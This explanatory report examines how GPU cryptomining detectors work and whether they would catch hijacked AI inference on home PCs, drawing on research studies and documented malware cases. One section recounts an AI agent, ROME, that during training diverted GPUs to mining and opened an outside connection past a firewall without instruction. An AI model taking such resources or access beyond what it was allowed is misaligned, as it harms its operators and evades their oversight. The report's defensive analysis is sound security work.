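A miner does the same small calculation over and over. It feeds a number into a hash function, checks whether the output wins a reward, and moves on to the next number. A GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card from 2017, can do this about 32 million times per second. The miner doesn't have to wait for requests, and it earns nothing while idle.

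*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes Ethash, a common mining algorithm. For each hash, the GPU does some arithmetic, reads from 64 random places in a large table in video memory, and then does more arithmetic. The memory reads reduce the advantage of specialized mining chips over ordinary graphics cards.

A miner keeps the GPU under constant load, draws steady power and occupies a fixed amount of memory. A game's load varies much more because each scene requires different work.

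### Detectors that use the computer's own readings

Many mining detectors monitor the main processor. In *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* (2023), Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth used the processor's performance counters, which record events inside the chip such as completed instructions. A consumer processor can track only a few kinds of event at once, so they identified the most informative ones. Their detector recognized mining on the processor with 96% accuracy.

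The original detector failed when the miner used the GPU instead of the CPU. Pott and colleagues then added five GPU readings: fan speed, temperature, power draw, memory utilization and load. Machine-learning classifiers using these readings detected 99.86% of GPU mining, and the monitoring hardly slowed the computer.

A detector that monitors only the main processor would probably miss hijacked inference too, because a model that fits in video memory leaves that processor with little to do. It is less clear whether classifiers that detect mining from GPU readings would also detect inference. A running model would change those readings, but the classifiers learned what they look like during mining.

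In *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, Tanana (2024) considers some of the five readings unreliable or redundant. Fan speed and temperature, for example, are closely linked and depend on more than the GPU's load.

Tanana's own detector uses a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions about a program's GPU load, how much that load varies, and how much memory the program uses. To write the questions, Tanana ran three configurations of the mining program XMRig on a Windows 11 PC with a 12 GB Nvidia card and compared them with three legitimate programs. The miners kept the GPU busy at a nearly constant level and filled almost all of its memory. The load from the 3D program Blender and the game *Elden Ring* varied more. FurMark, a stress test, had a load as steady as a miner's but used memory differently.

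The finished rule caught 8 of 10 other miner configurations. It missed two because it detects only a steady load, which they didn't have. It also flagged one of five other legitimate programs, the benchmark PassMark. It did not flag a second benchmark, a game, the 3D program Maya or a YouTube video.

With only five tests, one false alarm is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true false-alarm rate from below 1% to about 70%. Tanana also tested ordinary mining software, not live malware. A version for home users might have to get each program's memory use from Windows instead of Nvidia's tool.

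### A sensor outside the computer

Xiao and colleagues attached MagTracer's magnetic sensor to the outside of a PC, where it picked up the magnetic field from the GPU's power cables. MagTracer is a separate device with no network connection, so an intruder who controls the computer cannot reach it, as with a plug-in power meter. The sensor costs about $3, and the whole prototype, including a small computer to process the signal, costs about $40.

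The device detects the rhythm of mining. A GPU can't work on every hash at once, so it fills its processing units with a batch, finishes it and starts the next. Each batch produces a peak in the magnetic signal. The GTX 1080 Ti has 28 processing units, and each has room for about 800 hashes at a time, which makes 22,400 per batch. At 33 million hashes per second, the rhythm is:

33,000,000 ÷ 22,400 ≈ 1,473 batches per second

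The sensor found a strong peak at around 1,500 hertz. The peak's frequency differs between cards, so MagTracer estimates a range from the card's specifications. It then splits about one second of signal into 75 pieces and checks whether the most prominent peak in each piece falls within that range. A classifier decides based on the share of pieces with such a peak, the height of the peaks and the similarity between pieces.

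Xiao and colleagues tested MagTracer on 14 Nvidia and AMD cards. They made 18,998 recordings of mining and 57,820 recordings of harmless tasks. The 80 harmless tasks included games, video processing and the training of AI models, and 36 of them kept the GPU more than 99% busy, so load alone could not have distinguished them from mining. MagTracer detected 98.6% of the mining recordings on average, and its false positive rate was at most 0.69% on any card. It worked less well when the GPU was running other tasks at the same time, and it detected fewer than half of the mining recordings made alongside the most demanding games.

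In an article in Communications of the ACM, the security consultant Jay Abbott asked for false positive rates on work that resembles mining, such as rendering or hash cracking (guessing passwords by hashing many candidates). The harmless tasks in MagTracer's tests included graphics and cryptography, but the published rates combine all the tasks on each card. None of the tasks was language model inference, so MagTracer's false positive rate could be higher on a PC whose owner runs a chatbot.

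### Mining and inference compared

| Feature | Mining | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Steadiness | Constant load while the miner runs | Load rises with each request and falls afterward, unless there is always another request waiting |
| Video memory | Constant, and nearly full in Tanana's test | Mostly constant while the model is loaded, even between requests; the amount depends on the model |
| Power | Steady, at a level that depends on the coin | Higher in prefill than in decode, and close to idle between requests |
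| Rhythm | A short calculation in batches, hundreds or thousands of times per second | One longer step for each token, made up of many similar layers |

Tanana's rule relies on a constant load, so it might flag a hijacked model with an unbroken queue of requests but would probably miss one that receives only a few an hour.

Memory use is a closer match, because miners and models both hold memory for as long as they are loaded. But Tanana's rule requires a nearly full card, and a 6 GB model would fill only half of the card in that test. Mining doesn't always fill the card either, since Xiao and colleagues say a typical mining algorithm needs around 4 GB. A rule that flagged any program holding several gigabytes for hours would catch both miners and models, along with many harmless programs.

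A busy model draws power less evenly than a miner does. *Minos* (2026) grouped GPU programs by how their power draw changes over time. On an AMD data center chip, a model with 8 billion weights produced short spikes above the chip's rated limit throughout each run, while a scientific program in the same study stayed near idle between rare bursts. A home card that answers one request at a time may not produce such high spikes, but a classifier trained on a miner's flat power draw would still need retraining to recognize inference.

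MagTracer depends most heavily on a pattern that inference may lack. When Xiao and colleagues removed either the arithmetic or the memory reads from Ethash, the magnetic peak disappeared. They conclude that other repetitive programs are unlikely to produce a similar signal, because only miners are also limited by memory speed. But decode is also repetitive and limited by memory speed. It involves much less arithmetic than mining, though, and prefill does a lot of arithmetic relative to its memory reads, so it is unclear whether either phase would produce the peak.

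Inference could even resemble mining in frequency. Many models with around 8 billion weights have 32 layers, the successive stages that process each token. At 50 tokens per second, the GPU works through 32 × 50, or 1,600, layers per second, which is within the range where MagTracer would look for a miner on 9 of the 14 cards. The device could flag the model as a miner if each layer left a clear peak, but otherwise it probably wouldn't.

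The sensor should transfer to inference more easily than the rule for interpreting its signal. The same is true of the readings Pott and colleagues used, because power, load and memory activity all change when a model runs. In both cases, researchers would need to record models running on home PCs and train a new classifier. Tanana's rule needs no training, but someone would have to rewrite its checks on steadiness and memory.

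### Classifiers that include AI workloads

AI governance researchers have trained classifiers on AI workloads to help inspectors find out whether someone is secretly training a model. They therefore treat inference as a permitted activity. A hijacking detector would have to flag inference instead.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the closest study to hijacked inference. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine standard readings from Nvidia GPUs once per second, including power, temperature, load and occupied memory. The GPUs included an RTX 4050 in a gaming laptop, an RTX 5080 in a desktop, and data center chips. The 1,404 runs included 264 of language model inference, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, and 36 of rendering or video processing.

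A classifier used 166 features from each 30-second window, such as averages, variation and repeating patterns. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and a false positive rate of 3.06%. These results don't show how well it separates inference from mining or games, because all three count as "not training." The version the researchers recommend for actual use first decides whether the work is AI, and only then whether it is training. The first step is the relevant one for hijacked inference, since a home user is unlikely to care whether an intruder is training a model or running one.

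Rahman and Tajdari also show why a detector should track changes over time rather than rely on a single reading. They compared how much arithmetic different programs do for each byte they fetch from memory. In 101 of 286 configurations that involved no training, this ratio fell in the range typical of training. Prefill matched training almost exactly, while decode remained limited by memory speed. A detector that learned to recognize inference only from decode could therefore mistake prefill for training.

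The researchers checked the RTX 5080's power readings with an ordinary smart plug. Under normal workloads, each additional watt reported by the GPU corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. An owner could also use a smart plug to check whether a GPU that reports no activity is really idle.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current in a GPU's power cables with an external probe. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads on an Nvidia H200, a data center chip. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data.

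This result supports the idea of adapting MagTracer. The probe took almost 10 million samples per second, but when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the data to about 38,000 samples per second, close to MagTracer's rate, accuracy was still 94.6%. However, their probe was clamped around the cables, so it had a cleaner signal than a sensor on the outside of a case would. The inference in their test was also unusual, because the models processed text in a continuous loop, as in prefill, and generated no answer. The other workloads were mostly basic operations, such as sorting or multiplying matrices, and included no games or miners.

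For *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024), Arefin and Serwadda plugged a current sensor into the ports of a home desktop with an RTX 2060 Super. Heavy GPU work caused tiny fluctuations in the power at those ports. Using readings from the HDMI port, a classifier identified with 94.25% accuracy which of 10 families of image-recognition networks was running. Arefin and Serwadda present this mainly as a way to spy on someone, but suggest that owners could use similar devices to detect hidden mining. The test shows that a home PC leaks detailed information about inference, but the classifier only had to choose from a list of image networks, which is a different task from finding an unknown language model among games and other programs.

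Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, compared readings from a data center card during six activities, including training, inference and mining. The activities were easy to distinguish, but some did not closely resemble real workloads. The "inference" test ran a tiny network with regular pauses, and the "mining" test ran a matrix multiplication that the researchers labeled as a miner. The GPU's reported load was 0% during the mining test, whereas the real miners in Tanana's test kept the GPU almost fully busy. The results are therefore weak evidence about real miners and models.

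GPU readings can reveal details of a model as well as the type of work. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes Energon, a system that used power and temperature readings to identify a model's family and some of its design without administrator rights. A detector might use such details to match an unexplained load to a known model. Detailed readings could also reveal which models an owner runs legitimately, so sending them to a security company would reduce the owner's privacy.

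### Unfamiliar computers and programs

Detectors often perform best on the computers and programs they were trained on. MagTracer's main test used 70% of the recordings from each card for training and the rest for testing, so the classifier had already been trained on every card in the test. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on one card and tested it on the other 13, average detection fell from 98.6% to 83.3%. Detection was only 49% on the RTX 3070, which had a noisier signal.

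More varied training data can help. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also did poorly when it was trained on a single home card and tested on data center chips. When trained on eight GPU models, it was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, whichever one they left out. A security company that wanted to detect inference on home PCs would therefore need examples from many cards, but perhaps not every model on the market.

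Detectors can also be less accurate on types of program that were not in their training data. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, tested six common types of classifier on network attacks, using older public data because no public dataset of cloud cryptojacking was available. Accuracy was above 99.5% when the test attacks were of the same types as the training attacks, but fell to between 77% and 80% when the test included new types. The data were not GPU readings, so the size of the drop may not apply to hijacked inference, but a language model would similarly be a new type of program for a detector trained on miners.

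Very high accuracy can result from a flaw in the data. In another dataset, Chakravorty and Elsayed found that attacks occurred in separate blocks of time. A classifier given each record's time was over 99.99% accurate, largely because the times indicated which records were attacks. GPU recordings could have the same flaw if researchers ran all the miners on a warm afternoon and all the harmless programs on a cool morning.

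### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a detector with a 98% detection rate and a 0.7% false positive rate, roughly MagTracer's results, checks one million PCs once each. If 1,000 of them are hijacked, it finds 980, but it also flags 0.7% of the other 999,000, which is 6,993 PCs. Only about 12% of the 7,973 alarms are correct.

The reason is the base rate, the share of all PCs that are in fact hijacked. When it is low, even a small error rate among the many harmless PCs produces more alarms than all the hijacked ones. In general:

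share of alarms that are right = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [(detection rate × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

With the same detector and one million PCs, the results depend heavily on how common hijacking is:

| Hijacked PCs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 6,930 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 6,993 | 12% |
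| 100 | 98 | 6,999 | 1.4% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to reality for hijacked inference. If 1,000 PCs were hijacked, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, a seventh of MagTracer's, for half of the alarms to be correct. The rates from Tanana's small test, 80% detection and 20% false positives, would produce 800 correct alarms and 199,800 false ones.

Chakravorty and Elsayed saw this effect in their data, where about 3% of the test records were attacks. Most of their classifiers were about 96% accurate overall, yet 57% of their alarms were false. One classifier was almost always right when it raised an alarm, but missed more than a quarter of the attacks.

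### From samples to computers

The calculation assumes one check per PC, but published rates usually cover short samples. MagTracer's false positive rate applies to recordings of about one second, and a device that ran all day would make 86,400 of them. If 0.7% of these caused false alarms, a harmless PC would produce about 600 a day.

Real errors would probably not be spread so evenly. A program that resembles a miner might trigger an alarm every second it runs, while most other programs never trigger one. Software can wait until many samples agree before it alerts the owner, which removes occasional errors but not the repeated ones from a program like this. The detection rate also changes over longer periods. A detector that relies on GPU load has many chances to recognize a model that runs all night, but none while the model is idle.

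Legitimate models make the base-rate problem worse. Suppose that 2% of the million PCs, or 20,000, run a local model with the owner's permission. A detector that caught every running model and never mistook another program for one would flag all of them along with the 1,000 hijacked PCs. Fewer than 5% of its alarms would point to hijacked PCs, compared with 12% in the first example.

A second check can help if it uses different evidence. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) detects mining traffic and confirms its alarms automatically, so that false alarms don't overwhelm analysts. Mining suits this approach because miners typically stay connected to mining pools, which distribute work and share the rewards. A hijacked model doesn't need such a service, so investigators would have to look for other evidence, such as a model file that nobody in the household can explain.

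Suppose 90% of the hijacked PCs in the first example have such a file, and so do 5% of the PCs with false alarms. Checking for it would leave 882 correct alarms and about 350 false ones, so about 72% of the alarms would be correct. The improvement would be smaller if most of the false alarms came from people who run their own models, because their PCs have model files too. In that case, asking whether anyone installed the model would be more useful than another technical test.

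The base rate of hijacking is also higher among PCs whose owners already have a reason for suspicion. If 1 in 10 PCs with unexplained fan noise every night were hijacked, 94% of the detector's alarms on those PCs would be right. The 1 in 10 figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such noise has a criminal cause.

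## How cryptomining malware was found in practice

In laboratory tests of detectors, researchers start the miner themselves. Documented infections show who noticed a miner in practice and, in a few cases, how long that took. In the published cases, an owner saw unexplained load, antivirus software gave a warning, network traffic revealed the miner, or researchers examined the attacker's server or program. Several of the affected machines were AI servers rather than home PCs, and in one case an AI agent started the mining itself during training.

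### Gamers who noticed their own graphics cards

In April 2013, thousands of gamers had a hidden bitcoin miner on their PCs, and some of them noticed. ESEA, which hosted competitive online games, required its subscribers to install an anti-cheat program that had full administrative access to their computers. According to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint* (2013), an ESEA developer used the program to mine bitcoins on customers' graphics cards from April 12 to April 30, only while the customers were away.

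WeLiveSecurity (2013) quoted a forum post from a player who had seen GPU load above 90% on an idle computer for two days. The temperature was in the high 60s to low 70s, presumably in Celsius, which the player called hot for that card. Other players complained of overheating hardware and antivirus warnings, according to the trade magazine CIO. A user found the cause by examining ESEA's program, which contained GPU mining software.

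ESEA's co-founder Eric Thunberg first said the miner had run for two days because of a technical error and had produced about two bitcoins. In a second statement, which the gaming site GosuGamers published, he said it had been running since April 14 and had produced about 29 bitcoins, worth roughly $3,600. He added that the antivirus warnings appeared because the miner ran as a separate program.

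bit-tech's *E-Sports company fined over Bitcoin malware* puts the number of affected computers at over 14,000, citing the Attorney General's office. The complaint mentions only thousands, and 14,000 was also the membership that ESEA advertised, so fewer computers may actually have mined. If all 14,000 did, each earned about 26 cents.

ESEA agreed to a $1 million settlement. It had to pay $325,000, and the rest would lapse after ten years without further violations, according to The Register's *Gaming co ESEA hit by $1m fine for hidden Bitcoin mining enslaver* (2013). Thunberg had already admitted the mining, but he and ESEA denied the state's allegations, and ESEA told PCGamesN that the state had misunderstood what happened.

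The case shows that owners can notice a hidden GPU program from its load and heat, though conditions for detection were unusually good. The victims were gamers, who are more likely than most people to monitor a graphics card. They used the same program and forum, so a player with a hot card could find out that others had the same problem. Even so, the mining lasted more than two weeks. Victims of hijacked GPU inference might have no program or forum in common.

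### The 2026 campaign against owners of powerful PCs

Security companies have been finding GPU miners for at least 15 years. SonicWall's *New GPU Bitcoin Miner Trojan spotted in the wild* (2011) describes an early one, which the company analyzed after receiving reports. A much more elaborate campaign in 2026 shows what security software now looks for.

In May 2026, Microsoft described a criminal campaign targeting people with powerful graphics cards. Since March, it had identified more than 150 malicious domains linked to the campaign, which offered fake downloads of popular free utilities. These included FurMark, a stress test, and HWMonitor, which displays a computer's temperatures. People who want such tools are likely to own a powerful GPU, and Microsoft concluded that the criminals cared more about the value of each machine than about the number they infected. Someone looking for computers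 to run a model on would want much the same victims.

Most victims reached the fake sites through manipulated search results. In April, Microsoft also saw reports of AI chatbots recommending the malicious links, and found traffic records in which chatbots were a possible source of visits.

The infection then took several steps:

1. The victim downloaded an archive that contained the real utility and a malicious program library. The utility loaded the library when it started.
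2. The library silently installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate program that technicians use to control computers remotely. Here it connected the PC to the attackers' server.
3. Through this connection, the attackers installed a program that would manage the mining. It set up six ways to restart itself, told Microsoft's antivirus to ignore its files, and ran its code inside a genuine Microsoft program.
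4. This program sent the attackers a description of the PC, including the GPU model, the current GPU load and temperature, and the installed antivirus.
5. It downloaded one of three GPU mining programs and started it.

The miner paused when the owner was using the computer, so slow games would have been a poor way to discover it.

Ending the miner in Task Manager wouldn't have removed it. The managing program regularly checked its six restart methods and restored any that were missing. ScreenConnect left the attackers with remote access, which Microsoft warns they could have used for data theft or ransomware. They could also have installed an AI model through that access, although Microsoft doesn't report that they did.

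Microsoft says its Defender security software detected and blocked activity from the campaign. The company doesn't say how many PCs the attackers infected, how long the miner stayed on them, or what first drew its analysts' attention.

### What set off the alerts

Microsoft published a list of 12 activities in this campaign that Defender can detect, with the name of the alert for each. Readers can use the list to check whether detection relied on GPU load.

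| What the alert concerns | Number of entries | Activity that Defender detects | Would it also apply to a model installed this way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | 3 | A new remote-access service, an unexpected program library, suspicious use of the Windows installer | Yes |
| Known files | 2 | The mining program and the malicious library | Only the library |
| Persistence (starting again after a restart) | 3 | A scheduled task, a change to the registry's startup entries, a shortcut in the startup folder | Yes |
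| Antivirus exclusions | 2 | Attempts to make the antivirus ignore certain files or programs | Yes |
| Code injection | 1 | Malicious code placed inside a legitimate program | Yes |
| Remote commands | 1 | Suspicious commands sent through ScreenConnect | Yes |

Microsoft describes none of the 12 as a response to GPU load, temperature or power. It also published three searches that companies can run on their activity records, which look for a program in a particular folder, scheduled tasks with certain names, and the malicious library followed by a silent installation. None of the searches uses GPU readings, even though the malware collected GPU load and temperature from every victim.

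The alerts might still be more useful than a GPU detector in this case, because most of the activities on the list happen before mining starts. An alert about the installation can stop the attack before the GPU does any work. But if the attackers do get the miner running, nothing on the list is described as reacting to the GPU work itself, however long it runs.

An intruder who installed a model by the same route would probably set off most of the alerts in the table, because Defender would be reacting to the break-in, not the mining. The alert for the mining program wouldn't apply, and ordinary inference software such as llama.cpp is not malicious in itself. An intruder who used a different route could also avoid many of the other alerts, so the table doesn't show that Defender would detect hijacked inference in general.

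The alerts also differ in who would see them. Microsoft labels three of them as EDR and two as antivirus, and leaves the others unlabeled. Both antivirus alerts are for known files, which would not include a new program for running a model.

### Why a mining pool gives a miner away

A miner has to communicate with other computers to earn anything. Most miners connect to a mining pool, and that connection can reveal them to someone who has no access to the infected computer.

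The messages between a miner and its pool are very repetitive, as Xi and colleagues explain. After the miner signs up, the pool sends it a job, the miner returns results as it finds them, and the pool confirms each one. This continues for as long as the miner runs. Each kind of message usually fits into a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data, and stays the same size within one connection. In one of their examples, a job is 302 bytes, each result 217 and each confirmation 105. Encryption hides the messages' contents but leaves most of this pattern of sizes, timing and order visible.

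MineShark looks for the pattern in two stages. In the first, it records each packet's size, its direction and the delay since the previous packet. A neural network then checks groups of 50 packets for sequences that resemble mining, without needing to read their contents.

The second stage checks the alarms. If over 90% of the connections to an outside address look harmless, MineShark treats that address as an ordinary service. It ranks the remaining addresses by how long their connections last, how strongly those connections resemble mining and how few computers use the address at once. It then contacts the most suspicious addresses, imitating a miner requesting work. If an address replies like a mining pool, MineShark confirms the alarm. It uses the confirmed results to retrain the neural network.

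Xi and colleagues ran MineShark for ten months on a university network. It found connections to 105 mining pools before the university's commercial security systems blocked them. On average, it was five days ahead for unencrypted mining and 19 days ahead for encrypted mining. The commercial systems never detected 13 of the pools, which were active for up to 98 days.

The comparison favors MineShark, because the commercial systems blocked any pool they found first, which left MineShark no traffic from it to analyze. The 105 pools are therefore ones that the commercial systems had missed so far, and the number those systems caught is unknown. The study counted pools, not infected computers, and some of the mining may have been deliberate, since students and staff can also run miners.

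The trial also showed how much results can change outside the laboratory. After an update in July 2023, MineShark flagged 2.2% of what it checked, up from 0.2%, although the new version had a false positive rate of only 0.1% on test data. The update also tripled the number of mining addresses MineShark discovered. Over the whole trial, the second stage automatically removed more than 99.3% of false alarms, leaving about 100 suspicious addresses a day for further checks.

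This method would be hard to use at home, because MineShark can recognize an ordinary service by the thousands of people on a campus who connect to it, and a home has only a few users. A simpler option is to compare outside addresses with a list of known pools, but the list may lack new ones. When Xi and colleagues looked up the addresses they had found on VirusTotal, a service that collects security companies' verdicts, only 28.4% were already known to be connected to mining. Another 33.3% were linked to it later, and the rest still had no known link when the researchers submitted their paper.

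### Servers exposed by their traffic

Network monitoring has also uncovered miners on AI servers. On June 12, 2026, the security company Darktrace saw a cloud server repeatedly contact known mining infrastructure, according to Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026). The server had just downloaded the mining program XMRig. It ran LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to commercial AI models.

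Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, found a larger operation through a different kind of traffic. In early June 2026, the team was investigating attacks on a business security product. One victim contacted an unfamiliar server and soon began scanning the internet for other vulnerable devices. This led the team to PoeLLM, malware that finds its control server through words in a poem on the code-sharing site GitHub. Markovic's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) reports that most of the victims seemed to be running vulnerable AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama.

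The attacker posted the first version of the poem on April 13, about seven to eight weeks before the discovery, and started scanning widely in May. When researchers compared the first 900 victims, the main thing they had in common was contact with a Russian mining service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. Victims of a botnet that ran models instead of mining might not have had such a contact in common.

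A Black Lotus Labs engineer said in *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026) that PoeLLM can run commands on infected servers, which might let the attacker misuse the AI models on them. The team was still investigating whether the attacker had done anything beyond mining and scanning, so PoeLLM isn't a confirmed case of hijacked inference.

### The AI agent that mined during training

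Alibaba's ROME is the closest case to an AI agent taking computing power for itself. Its developers trained this language model to carry out software tasks by running code and using tools. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earns the best scores.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' paper on ROME, reports that early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

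They then compared the times of the firewall alerts with the model's activity logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and they found in the logs that the model had started these actions itself. It had diverted some of the GPUs to mining cryptocurrency. In another incident, it had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone get incoming traffic past the firewall. It had not been instructed to do either.

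The first warning came from the firewall, not from training metrics. Training already keeps GPUs busy, so high load would not have stood out the way it does on an idle home PC. *Let It Flow* doesn't report how many GPUs mined or for how long, and the only account of the incident is the developers' own.

The case is limited as evidence about hijacked inference. ROME was using GPUs that its developers had given it for another purpose, and it didn't break into anyone's home computer or install a copy of itself. If it had used the GPUs to run a model, there would have been no traffic resembling mining, though the developers might still have noticed the outside connection or the attempts to reach internal systems. After the alerts, they used logs of the agent's actions to find the cause, and a home computer is unlikely to have such detailed logs.

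### Finding the attacker's files

Researchers sometimes find a cryptomining campaign without hearing from a victim. On March 12, 2026, Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, learned of a suspicious server whose files were open to anyone. Over the next few days, the number of files grew from a handful to more than a hundred. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) explains that the files belonged to someone attacking ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI.

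People often run ComfyUI on computers with powerful GPUs, and Censys found more than 1,000 copies open to the internet. The attacker's own records showed 97 successful break-ins during one round of scanning. The malware mined on both CPUs and GPUs and made the victims' computers relay other people's internet traffic. The attacker's records are unusually direct evidence, but they don't show how many victims noticed or how long the miners had been running.

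A later version of the malware reserved Nvidia GPUs for its own miner, so other programs couldn't use them. Some owners' image generators would have stopped working, which would have been a clear sign of trouble. Censys doesn't report whether anyone discovered the miner this way.

Analysts can also start with a copy of the malware. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), a blog analysis written by an AI agent, describes a Linux program supplied by a group of malware researchers. The program looked harmless in automated tests, but closer analysis led to 16 related versions. Those from mid-November onward could offer Ollama servers a fake model that installs mining software. An owner who finds a recent model download on a server may also have reason to check for mining software.

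### What replaces the pool in inference

An intruder who hijacks a GPU for inference can send it tasks and receive the text through any server. Hijacked inference has no equivalent of a public pool that thousands of miners contact, so there may be no shared address for defenders to list. MineShark's final check would also be hard to adapt. Pool operators give work to strangers because they want more miners, but a criminal has no reason to let a server answer an unfamiliar computer.

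The amount of data is small. A token of English text averages about four characters, or four bytes. A 512-token prompt is therefore about 2 kilobytes, and a 300-token answer about 1.2 kilobytes. A model that wrote 50 tokens per second without a break would produce:

50 tokens × 4 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 17 megabytes per day

Prompts and message formatting add to this, sometimes multiplying it several times. But even 170 megabytes would be less data than an hour of high-definition video. An agent that sent 1,000 prompts of 32,000 tokens each would transfer about 128 megabytes of text, which is also easy to miss in a household's total data use.

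These are estimates. There don't appear to be any published measurements of the traffic from a hijacked model on a home PC, or any detector that researchers have tested on it.

Inference traffic may have a recognizable timing pattern. A request arrives, traffic pauses while the GPU processes it, and then the answer leaves. If the program sends each token as soon as it is ready, the answer goes out as small packets at a fairly steady rate. A detector might learn this pattern, but a legitimate chatbot serving other devices in the house would produce it too. Encrypted messages and other online services can also look similar.

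Network records are more useful when someone can match them to bursts of GPU work, but few homes record both. ROME's developers similarly compared firewall alerts with the agent's actions.

### Traces of a spreading worm

An intruder's program may also produce traffic that has nothing to do with inference. Guan and colleagues name three signs that their experimental worm leaves consistently:

- **Regular contact on unusual ports.** Copies of the worm report back through network ports (numbered channels for different services) that ordinary programs don't normally use.
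- **New SSH keys.** SSH is a common way to log in to another computer remotely. The worm adds its own key to each machine so that it can return without a password.
- **Repeated use of stolen passwords.** It tries the same login details on one machine after another.

Network monitoring could detect the first and third, while the second also leaves a change on the infected computer. Real attackers add such a key too. The malware that Rogue Authority analyzed protects a tool that adds its operator's SSH key to victims' machines.

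Defenders can use these signs to see how the worm spreads and stays in contact, but not to tell that it is running a model. This worm has no way to hide, but Guan and colleagues warn that a future one could. Their results therefore don't establish how visible a criminal's version would be.

Traffic between infected machines is another possible clue. Infected machines without a GPU depend on those with one, so much of the inference traffic may stay inside the local network. In a home, a camera or an old laptop might repeatedly contact the gaming PC. This would be unusual in many households, but a monitor that covers only the internet connection would not detect it.

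### The cases that nobody found

The documented cases include only miners that somebody discovered. Miners that went unnoticed may differ from these in ways that make them harder to detect.

| Case | What exposed it | Date of discovery or report | Known machines | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESEA | Owners' complaints and a user's examination of the program, with antivirus warnings | Around the end of April 2013 | Thousands, possibly 14,000 | 16 to 18 days |
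| ROME | Firewall alerts | Published December 2025 | Not stated | Not stated |
| ComfyUI attacks | Attacker's open server | March 12, 2026 | 97 in one round of scanning | Unknown |
| Fake utilities | Microsoft's security analysts; first clue not stated | Published May 2026 | Not stated | Unknown; domains identified since March |
| PoeLLM | Network traffic from one victim | Early June 2026 | More than 3,400 by October | About 7 to 8 weeks |
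| LiteLLM server | Connections to mining infrastructure | June 12, 2026 | 1 | Not stated |
| Fake Ollama models | Analysis of a malware sample | Published November 25, 2026 | Not stated | Unknown |

Only two of these seven cases give a reasonably clear idea of how long the miner ran before it was discovered. Averaging the two would probably underestimate how long miners in general go unnoticed, because miners that are still undiscovered can't be included.

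The same problem can make noise and heat seem more common among infected PCs than they are. Suppose 1,000 PCs have a hidden miner, which causes obvious noise and heat on half of them and little on the rest. If 20% of owners in the first group find the miner but only 1% in the second do, there will be 100 known cases with obvious noise and heat and five without. Obvious noise and heat would appear in 95% of the known cases, although only half of the miners caused them.

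Security companies tend to find what their products are designed to detect. Darktrace, which monitors network traffic, reported a case it had found that way, and Microsoft, which sells endpoint security, published a list of endpoint alerts. These reports can't show which method finds the largest share of miners. Home users are also less likely than companies to have someone investigate an alert and publish the result.

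Some direct evidence shows that detection tools miss cases. The commercial systems on the university network never detected 13 of the 105 pools that MineShark found. Black Lotus Labs told Kapko that many of PoeLLM's control servers never appeared on shared security tools either. These misses became known only because someone used a second method, and there may be other cases that both methods missed.

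The bias is probably stronger for hijacked inference. Security companies have studied mining's well-known programs, pools and traffic patterns for years, while a hijacked model may have none of these. The lack of confirmed cases on home PCs is therefore weak evidence that they don't exist. It is still some evidence, because a model installed the same way as the GPU miners Microsoft reported would set off many of the same alerts, and an analyst who investigated would have a good chance of finding several gigabytes of weights. If hijacked inference were already common among the infections that security companies investigate, some of those companies would probably have reported it.

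## What endpoint security covers on consumer machines

Security companies can find hijacked inference only on computers that run their software, and only if the software collects evidence that distinguishes hijacked inference from ordinary use. Most home PCs have some form of antivirus, but few have endpoint detection and response (EDR) software.

### How many home computers have antivirus

Windows 11 includes Microsoft Defender Antivirus, which Microsoft says protects the computer from the start without a subscription or installation. Macs also have built-in protection, called XProtect. The owner of a recent computer is therefore usually running antivirus, even if they have done nothing about security.

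Surveys give lower figures. For its *2025 Antivirus Trends, Statistics, and Market Report* (2025), the consumer site Security.org surveyed 1,003 US adults in September 2025. Among computer users, 69% of those with Windows and 37% of those with macOS said they had antivirus. The Windows figure is probably an underestimate, because some of the others probably had built-in protection and didn't know it or didn't count it. The share of PC owners who reported using real-time antivirus fell from 83% in 2022 to 63% in 2025, and Security.org suggests that growing reliance on built-in tools may be one reason.

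The survey also found that 9% of PC users with antivirus reported an infection in the past year, compared with 3% of those without. People with antivirus may take more risks online, or their software may find infections that other owners never discover. If the second explanation is right, owners without antivirus are less likely to learn that someone has hijacked their computer.

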